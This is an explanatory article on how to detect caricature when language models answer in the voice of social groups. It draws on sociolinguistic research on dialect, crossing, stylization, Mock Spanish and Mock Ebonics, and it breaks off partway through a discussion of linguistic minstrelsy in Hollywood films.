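# Detecting caricature when language models speak in the voice of social groups

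## What happens when a model is asked to speak as a member of a group

When a user asks a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a retired miner from Kentucky or a young Black woman from Chicago, its opinions, vocabulary and sometimes grammar change. The instruction is called a persona prompt, and the resulting text is a persona output. Some persona outputs come close to the way members of the group talk. Others are caricatures, which exaggerate the traits that set the group apart until little else is left. A persona output can also be a mock register, a stock imitation of a group's language that makes sense only to a reader who draws on a demeaning image of the group. Computer scientists have been trying to measure caricature in persona outputs since about 2023, and they borrow many of their ideas from sociolinguistics, the study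 of language in its social setting.

### Persona prompts

Persona prompts have two main uses. In simulation-based research, researchers ask a model to answer as different kinds of people, then use the answers to replace or supplement surveys, voting data or human ratings of text. In role-play products, companies offer characters and companions that customers can chat with, such as heroes from existing fiction, friends and romantic partners.

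Research prompts tend to be short. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) reproduces a common survey format. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will describe its identity and then answer some questions, followed by the line "Description: I am [persona]" and the question. The researcher fills the bracket with a race, gender, age or political leaning and changes nothing else. A template in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the more direct instruction "Please answer all questions as if you are", followed by a phrase such as "a person born and raised in a Latin American country".

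The wording of a prompt can change how a model portrays a group, and it varies between studies. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) classified the prompts used in 47 papers. Some address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some ask it to think of such a woman, and some stage an interview in which she has already stated her race and gender. The prompt may describe the group plainly, label it as a form would ("a person of gender 'female'") or imply it through a name like "Ms. Hernandez". When the researchers tested all nine combinations on five models, the interview format and the names produced less stereotyped text.

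Unlike a survey prompt, which is meant to get one answer on a stated topic, a character profile sets up a scene for a conversation that can run for hours. On Character.AI, a service where users build chatbots for each other, the creator can write a short description, a greeting that opens the conversation, a longer description of up to 500 characters for traits, history and mannerisms, and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) examined 2.1 million English greetings from the site. By a conservative count, about a quarter of the characters came from an existing fictional or real-life universe with a fan following. Only 33% of the characters had a long description, and 4% had a definition. The company's own guide, the *Character Book*, lists other influences on a reply, including users'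 ratings and the conversation so far. (The guide uses "persona" to mean the details that users enter about themselves.)

In both cases the model has to invent most of the person. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, object to this when developers use simulated customers to test customer-service bots, because a label such as "a confused client" leaves the model to guess how a confused client behaves. They instead specified how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use filler words or type in capitals. Most of the models they tested then kept closer to the intended style, though the result did not always sound natural. A demographic label such as "a Hispanic woman" also doesn't specify how the person talks, so the model fills in whatever its training text associates with the words.

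### The default voice

Judging a persona output by its distance from the default voice, the way a model answers when the prompt specifies no identity, risks treating that voice as neutral speech that belongs to no particular group. People make the same assumption about each other's speech. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is neutral and suits every occasion, so that other varieties look like departures from it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) argues that AI systems reproduce this belief through their training data, benchmarks and design. In the United States, the favored variety is close to the speech of educated white people, so *Rejected Dialects* (2025) calls it White Mainstream English. It is more commonly called Standard American English or Mainstream U.S. English.

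Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how firmly chatbots keep to Standard English. They wrote 287 requests, put each into Standard American English and six other varieties without changing the content, and compared the replies. On their scale, 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do and 0 means they do not differ at all. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English and between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, at 0.116 to 0.502. Someone who writes to a chatbot in African American English will therefore almost always get Standard English back, even though open models in the same study produced features of the variety when asked to.

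The habit comes partly from post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Raw models copied British spelling and informal style more readily than post-trained ones, though they hardly mirrored African American grammar either. Kou and colleagues also examined what preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, was rewarding despite the uniform output. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, preference tuning favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model lines. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis they had registered in advance found a clear effect in only two of the ten.

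Models given no identity also judge text more like some groups than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments without assigning them an identity. They compared the distribution of ratings with those of human annotators. All the raw models and most of the chat-tuned ones came closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and every model came closest to the college-educated. The models matched men and women equally well. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between White and Black annotators was a modest 0.089 for raw models and 0.047 for chat-tuned ones. The study measured ratings rather than ways of speaking, but its findings point in the same direction as the dialect results.

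Researchers need a baseline for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues used prompts that say only "person" or "user". They warn that this baseline is specific to the model and the setting, and that English speakers often hear "person" as "man". The linguist H. Samy Alim goes further in *Inventing "the White Voice"* (2023), which discusses the film *Sorry to Bother You*. In the film, a Black telemarketer starts making sales once he adopts a carefree "white voice". An older colleague tells him that white people don't really talk that way: "It's what they wish they sounded like." On this view, a voice that passes for neutral is also a performance, even if nobody notices it.

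### Dialect, register, indexicality and enregisterment

A dialect is a variety of a language spoken by a particular community, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Linguists use the word neutrally. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum compares calling Tosk a dialect of Albanian to calling the white-tailed deer a kind of deer.

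In corpus linguistics, a register is usually a way of using language that goes with a particular situation. A lawyer, for example, drafts a contract in one register and texts her sister in another. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) sets out this definition. Linguistic anthropologists use the word more broadly, for any set of forms that people recognize as belonging to a type of person or setting. The term "mock register" uses this broader sense.

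Indexicality is the way a linguistic form points to a kind of speaker, a stance or a situation beyond its literal meaning. Someone who writes "singin'" for "singing" may come across as relaxed, Southern or uneducated, depending on the reader. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) calls this range of associations the form's indexical field, a term from the linguist Penelope Eckert. Some of these associations are indirect, which matters for mock language.

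Enregisterment is the process by which a set of linguistic forms becomes publicly recognized as the speech of a type of person. The standard American example is Pittsburgh, which the linguist Barbara Johnstone studied. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) summarizes how the process unfolded there. People first notice that certain pronunciations and words go with certain social traits. Speakers then attach meanings to those forms, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and adjust their own speech accordingly. Eventually the community hears the forms together as "Pittsburghese", the speech of a stock local character called the Yinzer.

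The features people associate with a group's voice may not match how anyone in the group talks. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues make this point in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) using the "AI voice", a register that is now forming. They surveyed students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged text as machine-written. Students took neutrality and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while the editors took enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Both groups were confident that the voice exists. A model told to speak as a Pittsburgher may likewise draw on how Pittsburghers write or on how other people portray them, because its training text probably contains both.

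### African American English

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak (also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Black English or Ebonics). Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, cite a figure of 80 to 90% of Black Americans who speak it, whereas Pullum writes that many African Americans neither speak it nor know much about it. They probably disagree because speakers can include people who use a few features among friends or only those who command the full grammar. On either count, some Black Americans don't speak AAE, so a persona prompt that mentions only a person's race is not a request for it.

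African American English has strict grammatical rules. When the school board of Oakland, California, announced in 1996 that it would recognize the variety in its classrooms, newspapers around the world ridiculed the decision as an endorsement of slang and bad grammar. Three of the variety's features illustrate these rules.

The best-known grammatical feature of African American English is habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. The survey chapter *African American English*, by the linguist Lisa Green, shows how subtle the rule is. Speakers can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because pools are found there in one church after another, but they cannot use "be" this way about a single pool, because its location is permanent rather than recurring.

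The second feature is the null copula, which means that AAE speakers can sometimes leave out the verb "be" where it links a subject to what follows. Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, gives "She a teacher" beside "She is a teacher", but keeps the verb in "I'm happy" and "It's a dog". Pullum lists ten conditions under which the verb has to stay, including when it is in the past tense, when it is emphasized, and when it comes at the end of a phrase, as in "Couldn't nobody say what color he is".

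Negative concord means marking a single negative meaning at several points in a sentence, as in "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". Standard Italian has the same construction that schoolteachers call illogical in English. The ordinary Italian for "nobody telephoned" is *Non ha telefonato nessuno*, word for word "not has telephoned no one".

People who imitate a dialect can break its rules. During the Oakland affair, the *Washington Post* columnist William Raspberry published a mocking dialogue with a cab driver who speaks AAE. The dialect part runs to thirty-two words, and Pullum finds the same mistake in it four times. For example, the driver asks "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" when he means right now, so the "be" is wrong. The dialogue also contains no negative concord. Raspberry, who was Black himself, had picked up the most conspicuous form of the dialect without the rule that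 governs it. Text like his is part of the written record of AAE. Sandoval and colleagues note that some apparent AAE on social media comes from people who are not Black and are mimicking or mocking it. They also note that speakers have reason to be wary, given the discrimination they face at work and in school when they use the variety.

Most of the evidence on persona outputs concerns English, the United States and race. Kou and colleagues extend the dialect evidence to Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin, and Appalachian, British and Australian English, but they studied replies to users, not personas. Work on how models portray people also covers Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Asian and nonbinary personas, old and young people, conservatives and liberals, and some nationalities. It mostly examines what these personas talk about and how alike they sound, with much less attention to their grammar.

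### Faithful, stylized or mocking

A persona output can differ from the model's default voice for three reasons. It may be faithful to how people in the group talk. It may be stylized, meaning a noticeable and deliberate performance of a way of speaking, as when a novelist gives a character a voice. Or it may be mockery. The central question in detecting caricature is how to tell these apart, which may not be possible from the words alone.

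Human speech has the same ambiguity. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) describes research by the linguist Elaine Chun on Asian American high school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" style. A girl may use it to accommodate her immigrant parents when she talks to them, and two classmates may use it to make fun of people like her parents. A single remark can do both when it is quoted to the right audience.

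Suppose a model is told to answer as a Black woman from Atlanta, and it opens a reply about a new phone with "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". The sentence is grammatical in African American English, and plenty of people might say it. It is ordinary stylization if the user has been writing a short story with a character who talks like this. But if the prompt gave only her race and city, and every reply on every subject opens this way, the sentence starts to look like a joke about how Black women talk.

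## Crossing and stylization: speaking in a voice that belongs to others

People often imitate each other's voices, and their listeners may laugh along or take offense. Sociolinguists call one form of this "crossing." The British linguist Ben Rampton developed the idea by recording teenagers who knew each other well, so it isn't clear that it applies to a language model answering a stranger's prompt.

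### What counts as crossing

*Crossing* (Fought, 2012) quotes Rampton's short definition of crossing as "the use of language varieties associated with social or ethnic groups" to which the speaker does not normally belong. Rampton's full definition, which he describes as fairly stable since 1995, is stricter. The speaker has to perform, with some awareness of doing so, in a language, dialect or style that people can hear as anomalously "other", and the performance has to raise "questions of legitimacy and entitlement for the participants". For example, if a white boy puts on a Jamaican accent in front of Black classmates, one of them may well ask why he thinks he is entitled to use it.

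Stylization also breaks with ordinary talk, but it carries no strong sense that the speaker has trespassed over a social or ethnic boundary. *Interaction ritual and not just artful performance in crossing and stylization* (Rampton, 2009) gives the example of English pupils who put on "posh" and Cockney voices. Most of Rampton's work concerns ethnicity, but his definition of crossing covers other social boundaries too, so a man who speaks as a woman may also be crossing, depending on how the people present take it. Rampton objects when other researchers treat crossing purely as something speakers do, because hearers' interpretations are vital to his account.

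Nikolas Coupland, who studied English-language radio in Wales, gives the standard definition of stylization in *Dialect stylization in radio talk* (2002): "the knowing deployment of culturally familiar styles and identities" that depart from what people expect in the current setting. A presenter who suddenly sounds far more Welsh than usual, perhaps as a joke, is stylizing. *Imitation or Influence* (Lopez, 2009) quotes a passage in which Coupland also describes such talk as overdrawn, like a cartoon. This makes it harder to detect caricature by looking for exaggeration, because people who stylize often exaggerate on purpose and their listeners know it.

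### Teenagers in the South Midlands

The main evidence on crossing comes from one ethnically mixed neighborhood in the English South Midlands, where Rampton did two years of fieldwork, reported in *Minority Languages* (1999). He studied 23 children aged eleven to thirteen in 1984 and about 64 teenagers aged fourteen to sixteen in 1987, from Indian, Pakistani, African Caribbean and white English families. He gave them radio microphones, spent time with them, interviewed them and asked them to comment on the recordings. He collected about 68 incidents of crossing into Punjabi, about 160 exchanges involving a put-on Indian accent (which he calls stylized Asian English or Indian English), and more than 250 episodes with a clear influence from Caribbean Creole.

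In *Everyday antiracism in ethnolinguistic crossing and stylisation*, Rampton (2008) describes a game of badminton doubles at a youth club. Peter, a white fourteen-year-old, calls out "one nil" in a loud, strong Indian accent. One of his opponents, Imran, a good friend of Pakistani descent, replies about the score and doesn't comment on the accent.

In the dinner queue, by contrast, teenagers who spoke Punjabi at home used the same accent to tell off anyone who pushed in or wore odd clothes. The accent evoked the "babu", a bumbling figure from British stereotypes of colonial India, and implied that the offender was bumbling too. White and Black teenagers hardly ever used it this way on their Punjabi friends, since it would have sounded racist. During games, however, players used it to praise a good shot or keep everyone clear on the score, and white players used it fairly freely toward Punjabi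 friends.

Rampton sees everyday antiracism in much of this crossing. He rejects "ethnic absolutism", the belief that a person's ethnicity is fixed early in life and outweighs class, gender, neighborhood and everything else. He argues that if the teenagers had believed this, crossing would have caused constant fights. Instead, they often cited crossing as proof that friends from other backgrounds were "one of us".

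Most white and Asian teenagers also respected the boundaries between groups by avoiding Creole, or using little of it, when Black peers were around. Teenagers mostly crossed when everyday rules were already loose, such as during a game, a song or a row with a teacher. For this reason, Rampton says, crossing never amounted to a claim to be "really" Black or Asian, and everyone understood that the right to use the voice was temporary.

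He makes a large exception for the openly racist taunts that Black, white and Punjabi teenagers sometimes aimed, in the babu voice, at Bangladeshi youngsters, the most recent arrivals. Not everyone in Britain welcomed friendly crossing, either. Fought quotes a Black fifteen-year-old in South London, interviewed for an earlier study, who thought outsiders should "stick to their own culture". Rampton's favorable reading therefore depends on particular friendships in a particular place, as he acknowledges.

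At the end of the same article, Rampton warns that the commercial sale of ethnic forms has "very different dynamics", and that racism is sometimes its most striking feature. Bucholtz and Lopez (2011) reach a similar view in *Performing blackness, forming whiteness*, which looks at Hollywood films in which white actors use African American English. They write that crossing in everyday talk can express friendship, play, parody or contempt, but that its meanings in commercial media are often far more restricted. A company that sells a chatbot character with an ethnic voice is much closer to a film studio than to four friends at a youth club. Neither the company nor the studio can rely on years of friendship to show the audience how to take the accent.

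### Speaking with a voice and speaking against it

In one episode that Rampton recorded, the teenagers crossed to make fun of him. He was trying to get three boys to comment on some tapes, but they were too excited to listen. When he asked for more attention, Kazim, who was of Pakistani descent, boomed an apology in a strong Indian accent, and his friend Asif joined in. A little later, when Rampton moved the microphone, Kazim told him in Creole to stop.

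The apology was plainly fake. The boys were laughing, louder than before, and behaving nothing like the deferential babu. The stereotype also came from white British racism, so it was a good way to embarrass a white liberal researcher. Rampton found nothing in the Creole to suggest that Kazim was joking. Kazim seems to have wanted the microphone left alone, and Creole gave the demand more force because these teenagers linked it with rejecting illegitimate white authority.

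Rampton explains the difference with the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin's idea of double-voiced speech, in which someone uses another person's words for their own purpose, so that the listener can hear two intentions at once. In the unidirectional kind, the speaker goes along with the borrowed voice, as Kazim did in Creole. The gap between speaker and voice may shrink until they fuse, and then the speech is no longer double-voiced. In the varidirectional kind, the speaker gives the borrowed words an intention "directly opposed to the original one", as in the mock apology. Across Rampton's recordings, the teenagers nearly always kept a wide gap between themselves and the Asian English voice and a much narrower one between themselves and Creole.

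This contrast is more relevant to caricature than the definition of crossing is, because it distinguishes between two kinds of crossing. It is also harder to apply to a printed text. Rampton could also consider the boys' laughter, their volume and what they did next. A reader who saw only the words of the apology might have taken Kazim for a polite boy with an Indian accent.

### Habit and performance

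Some people use another group's variety all the time. Bucholtz and Lopez call this stylistic crossing and contrast it with stylized crossing, which is temporary and often draws attention to the difference between the speaker and that group.

Lopez finds both crossing and stylization in Hollywood films. In *Bringing Down the House*, Steve Martin plays a white lawyer who buys a young man's clothes to get into a nightclub, deepens his voice and puts on what he takes to be Black speech. When a man in the club tells him to stop, he immediately returns to his own voice to talk business. In *Black & White*, a white character called Will speaks with features of African American English throughout. His Black friends never question it, and the actor doesn't put on an accent. Lopez uses a test from the linguist Elaine Chun, who asks whether the speaker belongs to the group, whether the variety has prestige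 in that setting, and whether the speaker presents it as their own. An outsider who uses a low-prestige variety risks sounding mocking, even without intending to.

Some people who habitually speak another group's dialect stop counting as outsiders. In *Unexpected but authentic use of an ethnically–marked dialect*, Sweetland (2002) studied a 23-year-old white woman who consistently used many distinctive features of African American English. Sweetland argues that local ideas about race, class and place allow people to treat her as a member of the group. If that is right, membership depends partly on other people's acceptance, not on ancestry alone.

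Performing a dialect can affect the statistics of a person's speech. Speakers of African American English often drop a final "t" or "d", but they do so more in some kinds of word than in others. In *Speech style and authenticity*, Guy and Cutler (2011) used this pattern to compare nine white teenagers involved in hip-hop with three Black and two white rappers. According to the science magazine Nautilus, several of the teenagers overshot, showing a larger difference between kinds of word than native speakers do. The white rapper Eyedea and one of the Black rappers also overshot in their performance style. Overshooting therefore seems to be a sign that someone is performing, but it doesn't show whether the performer belongs to the group or feels contempt for it.

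These two contrasts are independent of each other. Peter's badminton accent was brief and put on, yet it was friendly. A persona output looks like a performance because it begins and ends with a prompt. But a companion character may keep one voice for months, and that voice will seem like a habit to the person chatting with it.

### Can a language model cross?

Using Rampton's short definition, someone could argue that every persona output is a case of crossing:

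1. A speaker crosses by using a variety that belongs to a group in which people do not accept the speaker as a member.
2. A language model is not a member of any social group.
3. A persona output in a group's voice uses that group's variety.
4. Therefore every persona output in a group's voice is crossing.

The argument is valid, but it also implies that the model is crossing when it explains a tax form in its default voice, since White Mainstream English is a group's variety too. Rampton's full definition avoids this result because it requires that listeners be able to hear the voice as out of place, and hardly anyone hears Standard English from a chatbot that way. The narrower and more reasonable conclusion is that a persona output is a candidate for crossing when somebody could hear its voice as one the model has no right to use.

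The second premise holds up fairly well. Sweetland's case shows that people can accept an unlikely speaker, but they were responding to a woman with a class position and local ties, and a model has neither. Someone might instead assign the model to the group its default voice most resembles, educated white Americans, but then it would still be crossing when it speaks African American English.

A more serious difficulty is that crossing is a departure from a speaker's usual voice, and a model trained on millions of people's writing may not have one. The evidence suggests that it does, at least in a statistical sense. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model texts from several registers and found that the model could adjust its style but remained distinguishable from people, for example by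 favoring nouns over verbs. Earlier models also handled other voices worse than their own. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded, on ten varieties of English. Responses were especially prone to stereotyping when the models were asked to imitate the style of prompts in non-standard varieties.

Even a recognizable style gives a model's readers much less to compare a persona with than Rampton's boys gave their listeners. Kazim's listeners knew him, so they could compare the babu voice with his usual manner and tell that the apology was fake. A model's default voice is largely a product of training decisions, and there may be no attitude behind it for the borrowed voice to agree or clash with. Bakhtin's contrast needs two intentions, and in a persona output the second has to come from a person, such as the user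 who asked for a joke.

A related problem is whether a model is entitled to use a group's voice. Peter could have lost a friend over that accent, and he had presumably learned when it was acceptable, but a model has no friends to lose. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT can't promise or assert anything, lacks beliefs and intentions, and can't take responsibility for its texts. If so, it can't claim a right to a voice either, and Coupland's word "knowing" doesn't fit it.

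This objection shows that the model itself isn't trespassing, but there is still a trespass, because hearers matter in Rampton's account. A Black user who gets an unrequested "yo, what's good" from a banking assistant may reasonably ask who thought that was all right. People also give models a social role during an interaction. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026) analyzed video of people using ChatGPT during their activities and found that they set the terms on which the model took part, at times treating it as something human-like. The question of entitlement can therefore arise in a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot can't answer it, so the question goes to the people who built, deployed or prompted it.

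The last objection does the most damage to the case for using crossing as a detector. If almost every marked group voice counts as crossing, the label applies equally to a careful piece of African American English and to a string of "yo"s. Among people, it also covers both Peter's badminton score and the taunts against Bangladeshi children. Rampton never meant the term to sort good speech from bad, and he says that answering "what was going on?" properly requires a close look at each episode.

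Rampton's teenagers kept mostly to settings that made it clear they weren't claiming to be members of the group. A short story is such a setting, since everyone knows that the author invented the character. In a simulated survey, though, the researcher instructs the model to say that it is a Black woman and then treats the answer as evidence of what Black women think, which is a claim that Rampton's crossers never made. By this standard, a mild dialect in a simulated survey may be more objectionable than a strong one in a comic novel.

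*DialectLLM* (2026), a system for generating conversations in different varieties of English, separates the dialect features that a model should understand from those it should produce. The researchers consulted expert native linguists about eWAVE, a large database of grammatical features in varieties of English worldwide. They concluded that as many as 90% of those features should not appear in a model's replies, and they warn that earlier work, which ignored the distinction, risks stereotyped and exaggerated dialect. The figure applies to a model replying to a dialect speaker. It can't serve as a general limit on personas, because a novelist who asks for a character's dialogue may want many more of the features.

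### Who answers for the words

The sociologist Erving Goffman offers a way to divide responsibility for what is said. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), he observes that "words we speak are often not our own" and that the word "speaker" covers several roles. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for conversation researchers, defines the animator as the person who produces the words, the author as the person who selected them, and the principal as the person whose beliefs or feelings they express. One person usually fills all three roles, but not always. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a story in which Ann repeats a remark that her husband Don once made. Ann is the animator, but Don is the author and has to answer for the remark.

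Larsen (2024), in *ChatGPT og afsenderroller*, used the scheme's roles to analyze ChatGPT. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, used them to ask who is responsible for academic work written with AI. They rename the author role "designer", which suits persona outputs well because their design has several contributors.

Suppose a survey prompt says only "I am a Black woman" and the model replies in a thick dialect. The model animates the reply, but several parties helped compose it. The researcher chose the kind of person, the model assembled the sentences, and the developer trained the model on countless strangers' writing in a way that made those sentences likely. The grammar of the reply presents a Black woman as the principal, the person whose views it expresses, but she doesn't exist. Nobody in the exchange holds these opinions, and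 a reader may attribute them to real Black women, who had no part in it.

Film comedies that put white characters in blackface deal with this gap openly. In *Minstrelsy speaking*, Lopez (2018) examined three of them and found that the white character could be the animator and author of the imitation but never its principal. Each film also needed a Black character to criticize, forgive or authorize the performance. Lopez also found that the films reinforce the representations they mock. A persona output usually has no such character, so unless the user belongs to the group, nobody in the conversation is in a position to object.

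Each party should answer for the choices it made. In the survey example, the researcher never asked for dialect, so the developer is responsible for a model that links race to a way of talking, and the researcher is responsible for presenting the result as the voice of a group. If a company deploys a model with a character profile that says "talks street", the company should answer for choosing that voice, although the developer decided how readily the model would adopt it. If a user asks for an impression of a colleague's accent in order to humiliate her, most of the blame belongs to the user.

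*Animation and Artificial Intelligence* (Stark, 2024) compares interactive AI to cartoon animation, which relies on stereotypes and hides the human labor behind the moving figure. Someone who complains about "what the chatbot said" similarly overlooks the people who made the chatbot.

### The same text for two users

Suppose two colleagues plan to speak at a bus driver's retirement party. Each asks the same model for a short toast in African American English, and both receive identical text. One is a Black woman who grew up speaking the variety, and the other is a white manager who has never spoken it.

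Any measure based only on the text will give both toasts the same score. They differ under Rampton's definition, because few guests will ask what entitles her to talk that way, while several may wonder about him. The guests might accept it from him, particularly if he has known the driver for twenty years and they are in the mood for a joke. Any crossing happens when he stands up to read. He becomes the animator of the toast, and he is also its principal because it expresses his own good wishes.

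The text itself can still be bad. If it misuses habitual "be", both copies contain the mistake. She will probably notice and fix it, but he will probably read it out, and the guests will hear a white manager getting their grammar wrong. Her group membership doesn't guarantee a kind toast either. She could use the same words to make the driver look like a fool, much as Punjabi teenagers used an Indian accent against Bangladeshi teenagers.

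The model generally can't tell which of them is typing, so the developer has to choose one policy for both. Refusing the request would deny her help in her own variety, while granting it would give him a script he may have no business performing. Rampton describes injustice between ethnic groups in these terms, as treating people alike when they differ in a way that matters or differently when they don't. The teenagers he studied could avoid both because they knew who was listening.

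## Mock language: how imitation comes to demean

Crossing can be friendly or hostile, so it can't explain why some imitations demean the people they imitate. Researchers who study mock language try to explain this. Their work began when the anthropologist Jane Hill noticed that white people in the American Southwest used a good deal of Spanish, although most of them couldn't speak it.

### Mock Spanish

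*Language, Race, and White Public Space* (Hill, 1998) describes a double standard for mixing Spanish and English. The Puerto Ricans in New York whom the anthropologist Bonnie Urciuoli studied felt so much pressure to keep the two languages apart in front of teachers and officials that fluent bilinguals sometimes couldn't speak at all. But White Americans who mixed Spanish into their English at faculty meetings and on the evening news, often with glaring mistakes, came across as relaxed and funny.

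Hill calls this white usage Mock Spanish. She collected it for several years from conversations, advertisements, greeting cards and coffee cups, and found four strategies:

- Speakers give a neutral or polite Spanish word a joking or negative sense. "Adiós" is an ordinary goodbye, but a pest-control company in Tucson advertised with "Adios, cucaracha" and a picture of a fleeing roach.
- They use a rude Spanish word as a euphemism for an English one, as on a coffee cup with the words "Caca de Toro".
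- They attach pieces of Spanish grammar, mostly "el" and "-o", to English words, as in "el cheapo".
- They mispronounce or misspell Spanish on purpose. "Fleas Navidad" turns up on Christmas cards every year, usually with a scratching dog.

*Mock Spanish*, an earlier and longer paper by Hill, traces the habit back to at least 1792, when people in Mobile called the jail the "calaboose", from the Spanish *calabozo*. Hill heard it in her own time mostly from educated, well-off people. She counted herself among them, having learned "el cheapo" on school playgrounds in a wealthy part of Los Angeles.

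### Two layers of meaning

People who use Mock Spanish explained to Hill that they had been around Spanish speakers, that they felt at home in the Southwest, or that it was funny. Hill uses the linguist Elinor Ochs's term direct indexicality for associations like these, which speakers recognize and acknowledge.

Indirect indexicality covers the associations that a hearer needs to make sense of the words, but that speakers don't acknowledge and usually deny. Hill argues that "mañana" works as a jokey word for "later" only if the hearer can picture Spanish speakers as lazy. She also collected a cartoon of the presidential candidate Ross Perot beside a chart reading "Perot for El Presidente". To find it funny, a reader has to compare Perot with a banana-republic dictator covered in medals he didn't earn.

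A scene in *Terminator 2* (1991) has both layers. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine in human form that protects a boy, John Connor. When the machine answers a request with "Affirmative", the boy tells it to listen to "the way people talk" and teaches it "No problemo", "Hasta la vista, baby" and some insults. By the end, its voice is a little more natural. The Spanish makes the machine likable, which is the direct layer. Hill adds that the "people" it learns from talk like a white boy from Los Angeles, so the scene treats white speech as simply human speech.

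The indirect layer shows in how the phrases are used. "Hasta la vista" is a polite way to say "see you later", but the boy recommends it for brushing people off. Hill thinks this reversal depends on the stereotype of a treacherous Spanish speaker whose friendly words mean the opposite. At the end of the film, the boy says "Adios" as he throws an evil machine's arm into molten steel, but the good machine, which he has come to love, says "Goodbye" when it goes into the same steel.

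People often begin a prejudiced argument with "I'm not a racist, but" because they can see how it will sound. Hill also points out that nobody would say "I'm not a racist, but no problemo", because the speaker isn't aware of having anything to disclaim. She therefore calls Mock Spanish covert racist discourse. Each use relies on the demeaning image and keeps it available for later jokes.

She makes the strong claim that without access to the demeaning images, nobody could find these expressions funny or even understand them. Her evidence is mostly close reading, which can show that an image fits a joke but not that every hearer needs that image to get it. She also notes that greeting cards often print Mock Spanish beside crude pictures of "Mexicans". In a published comment on the earlier paper, James Collins accepts the general argument but has more trouble finding a demeaning assumption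 behind the "-o" words than behind the other three strategies. A child who picked up "no problemo" from the film might well use it for years without thinking of any group of people.

Mangling a language for a joke seems to demean its speakers only where a demeaning image of them is already in circulation. "Mercy buckets", for *merci beaucoup*, mangles French just as "grassy-ass" mangles *gracias*, yet few people would say that it puts French speakers down. Hill observes that Americans mostly meet French in fashion advertising, where it stands for luxury. This claim is weaker than Hill's and easier to defend, and it is enough to make a persona output worth checking.

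### Mock Ebonics and the films

After the Oakland school board's resolution of December 18, 1996, parodies of African American English (AAE) spread across the early web. In *Mock Ebonics*, Ronkin and Karn (1999) examined 23 web pages of parody and analyzed nine closely. Those nine contained 225,726 words, more than four-fifths of the total.

Building on Hill's work, Ronkin and Karn found that the parodies followed a system with four kinds of strategy: graphemic-phonetic (using spelling to suggest pronunciation), grammatical, semantic (involving what words mean) and pragmatic (involving how people use language in a situation). The writers used these strategies to present the variety and its speakers as imperfect and inferior. According to Ronkin and Karn, the writers also shifted the blame for Black students' poor results from a racist society to the students and their community.

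The racism of Mock Ebonics is fairly transparent, as Barrett (2006) points out in *Language Ideology and Racial Inequality*, and readers can recognize it on such pages without a theory of indirect meaning. He adds that the writers aim their jokes at "speakers of Ebonics" rather than "African Americans", so they can express contempt for a way of talking in place of contempt for the people, which they might not express openly.

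Film actors imitate less crudely, but Bucholtz and Lopez argue that a version of blackface minstrelsy survives in the way white actors speak. Minstrelsy was a nineteenth-century form of American theater in which white performers darkened their faces with burnt cork and played comic Black characters from the South. Bucholtz and Lopez call the modern version linguistic minstrelsy. They collected 59 films from 1976 to 2008 in which a middle-class white character uses features of African American English (AAE). They left out films such as *8 Mile*, whose star, the white rapper Eminem, also talks this way offscreen at least some of the time. Their collection therefore shows how the mockery works, but not how common it is among white characters who use AAE.

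The actors were rarely fluent in African American English (AAE), and they chose much the same features. Nearly every film from the 1990s onward uses "yo" extremely often. The other slang is frequently about sex and violence. Invariant "be" is fairly common too, but the characters don't consistently use it for habitual actions, and sometimes it replaces "is". The actors also pronounce the vowel in "eye" as "ah" before sounds like "t", which is more typical of white Southern speech than of AAE.

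The film characters' speech mostly lacks the features that outsiders don't notice. AAE speakers can use "ain't" where Standard English has "didn't", but the characters rarely do, if ever. They seldom put the negative verb first, as in "Couldn't nobody say", and they never use words that few people outside the community know, such as "saddity" (stuck-up).

Using only a few features of a dialect doesn't prove mockery, though. Bucholtz and Lopez cite research by Lea Harper showing that Hollywood also simplifies the grammar of AAE when Black actors speak it. An earlier study of television comedies suggested that producers wanted characters to sound "black but not too black".

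In their account, three processes together turn an imitation into minstrelsy. All three appear in *Bringing Down the House*, a comedy in which Steve Martin plays Peter, a lawyer who visits a nightclub in borrowed clothes.

The first process, deauthentication, lets the audience know that the voice isn't the character's own. Before the nightclub scene, viewers have seen Peter criticize a Black woman, Charlene, for her slang, and they have seen him in his usual suit.

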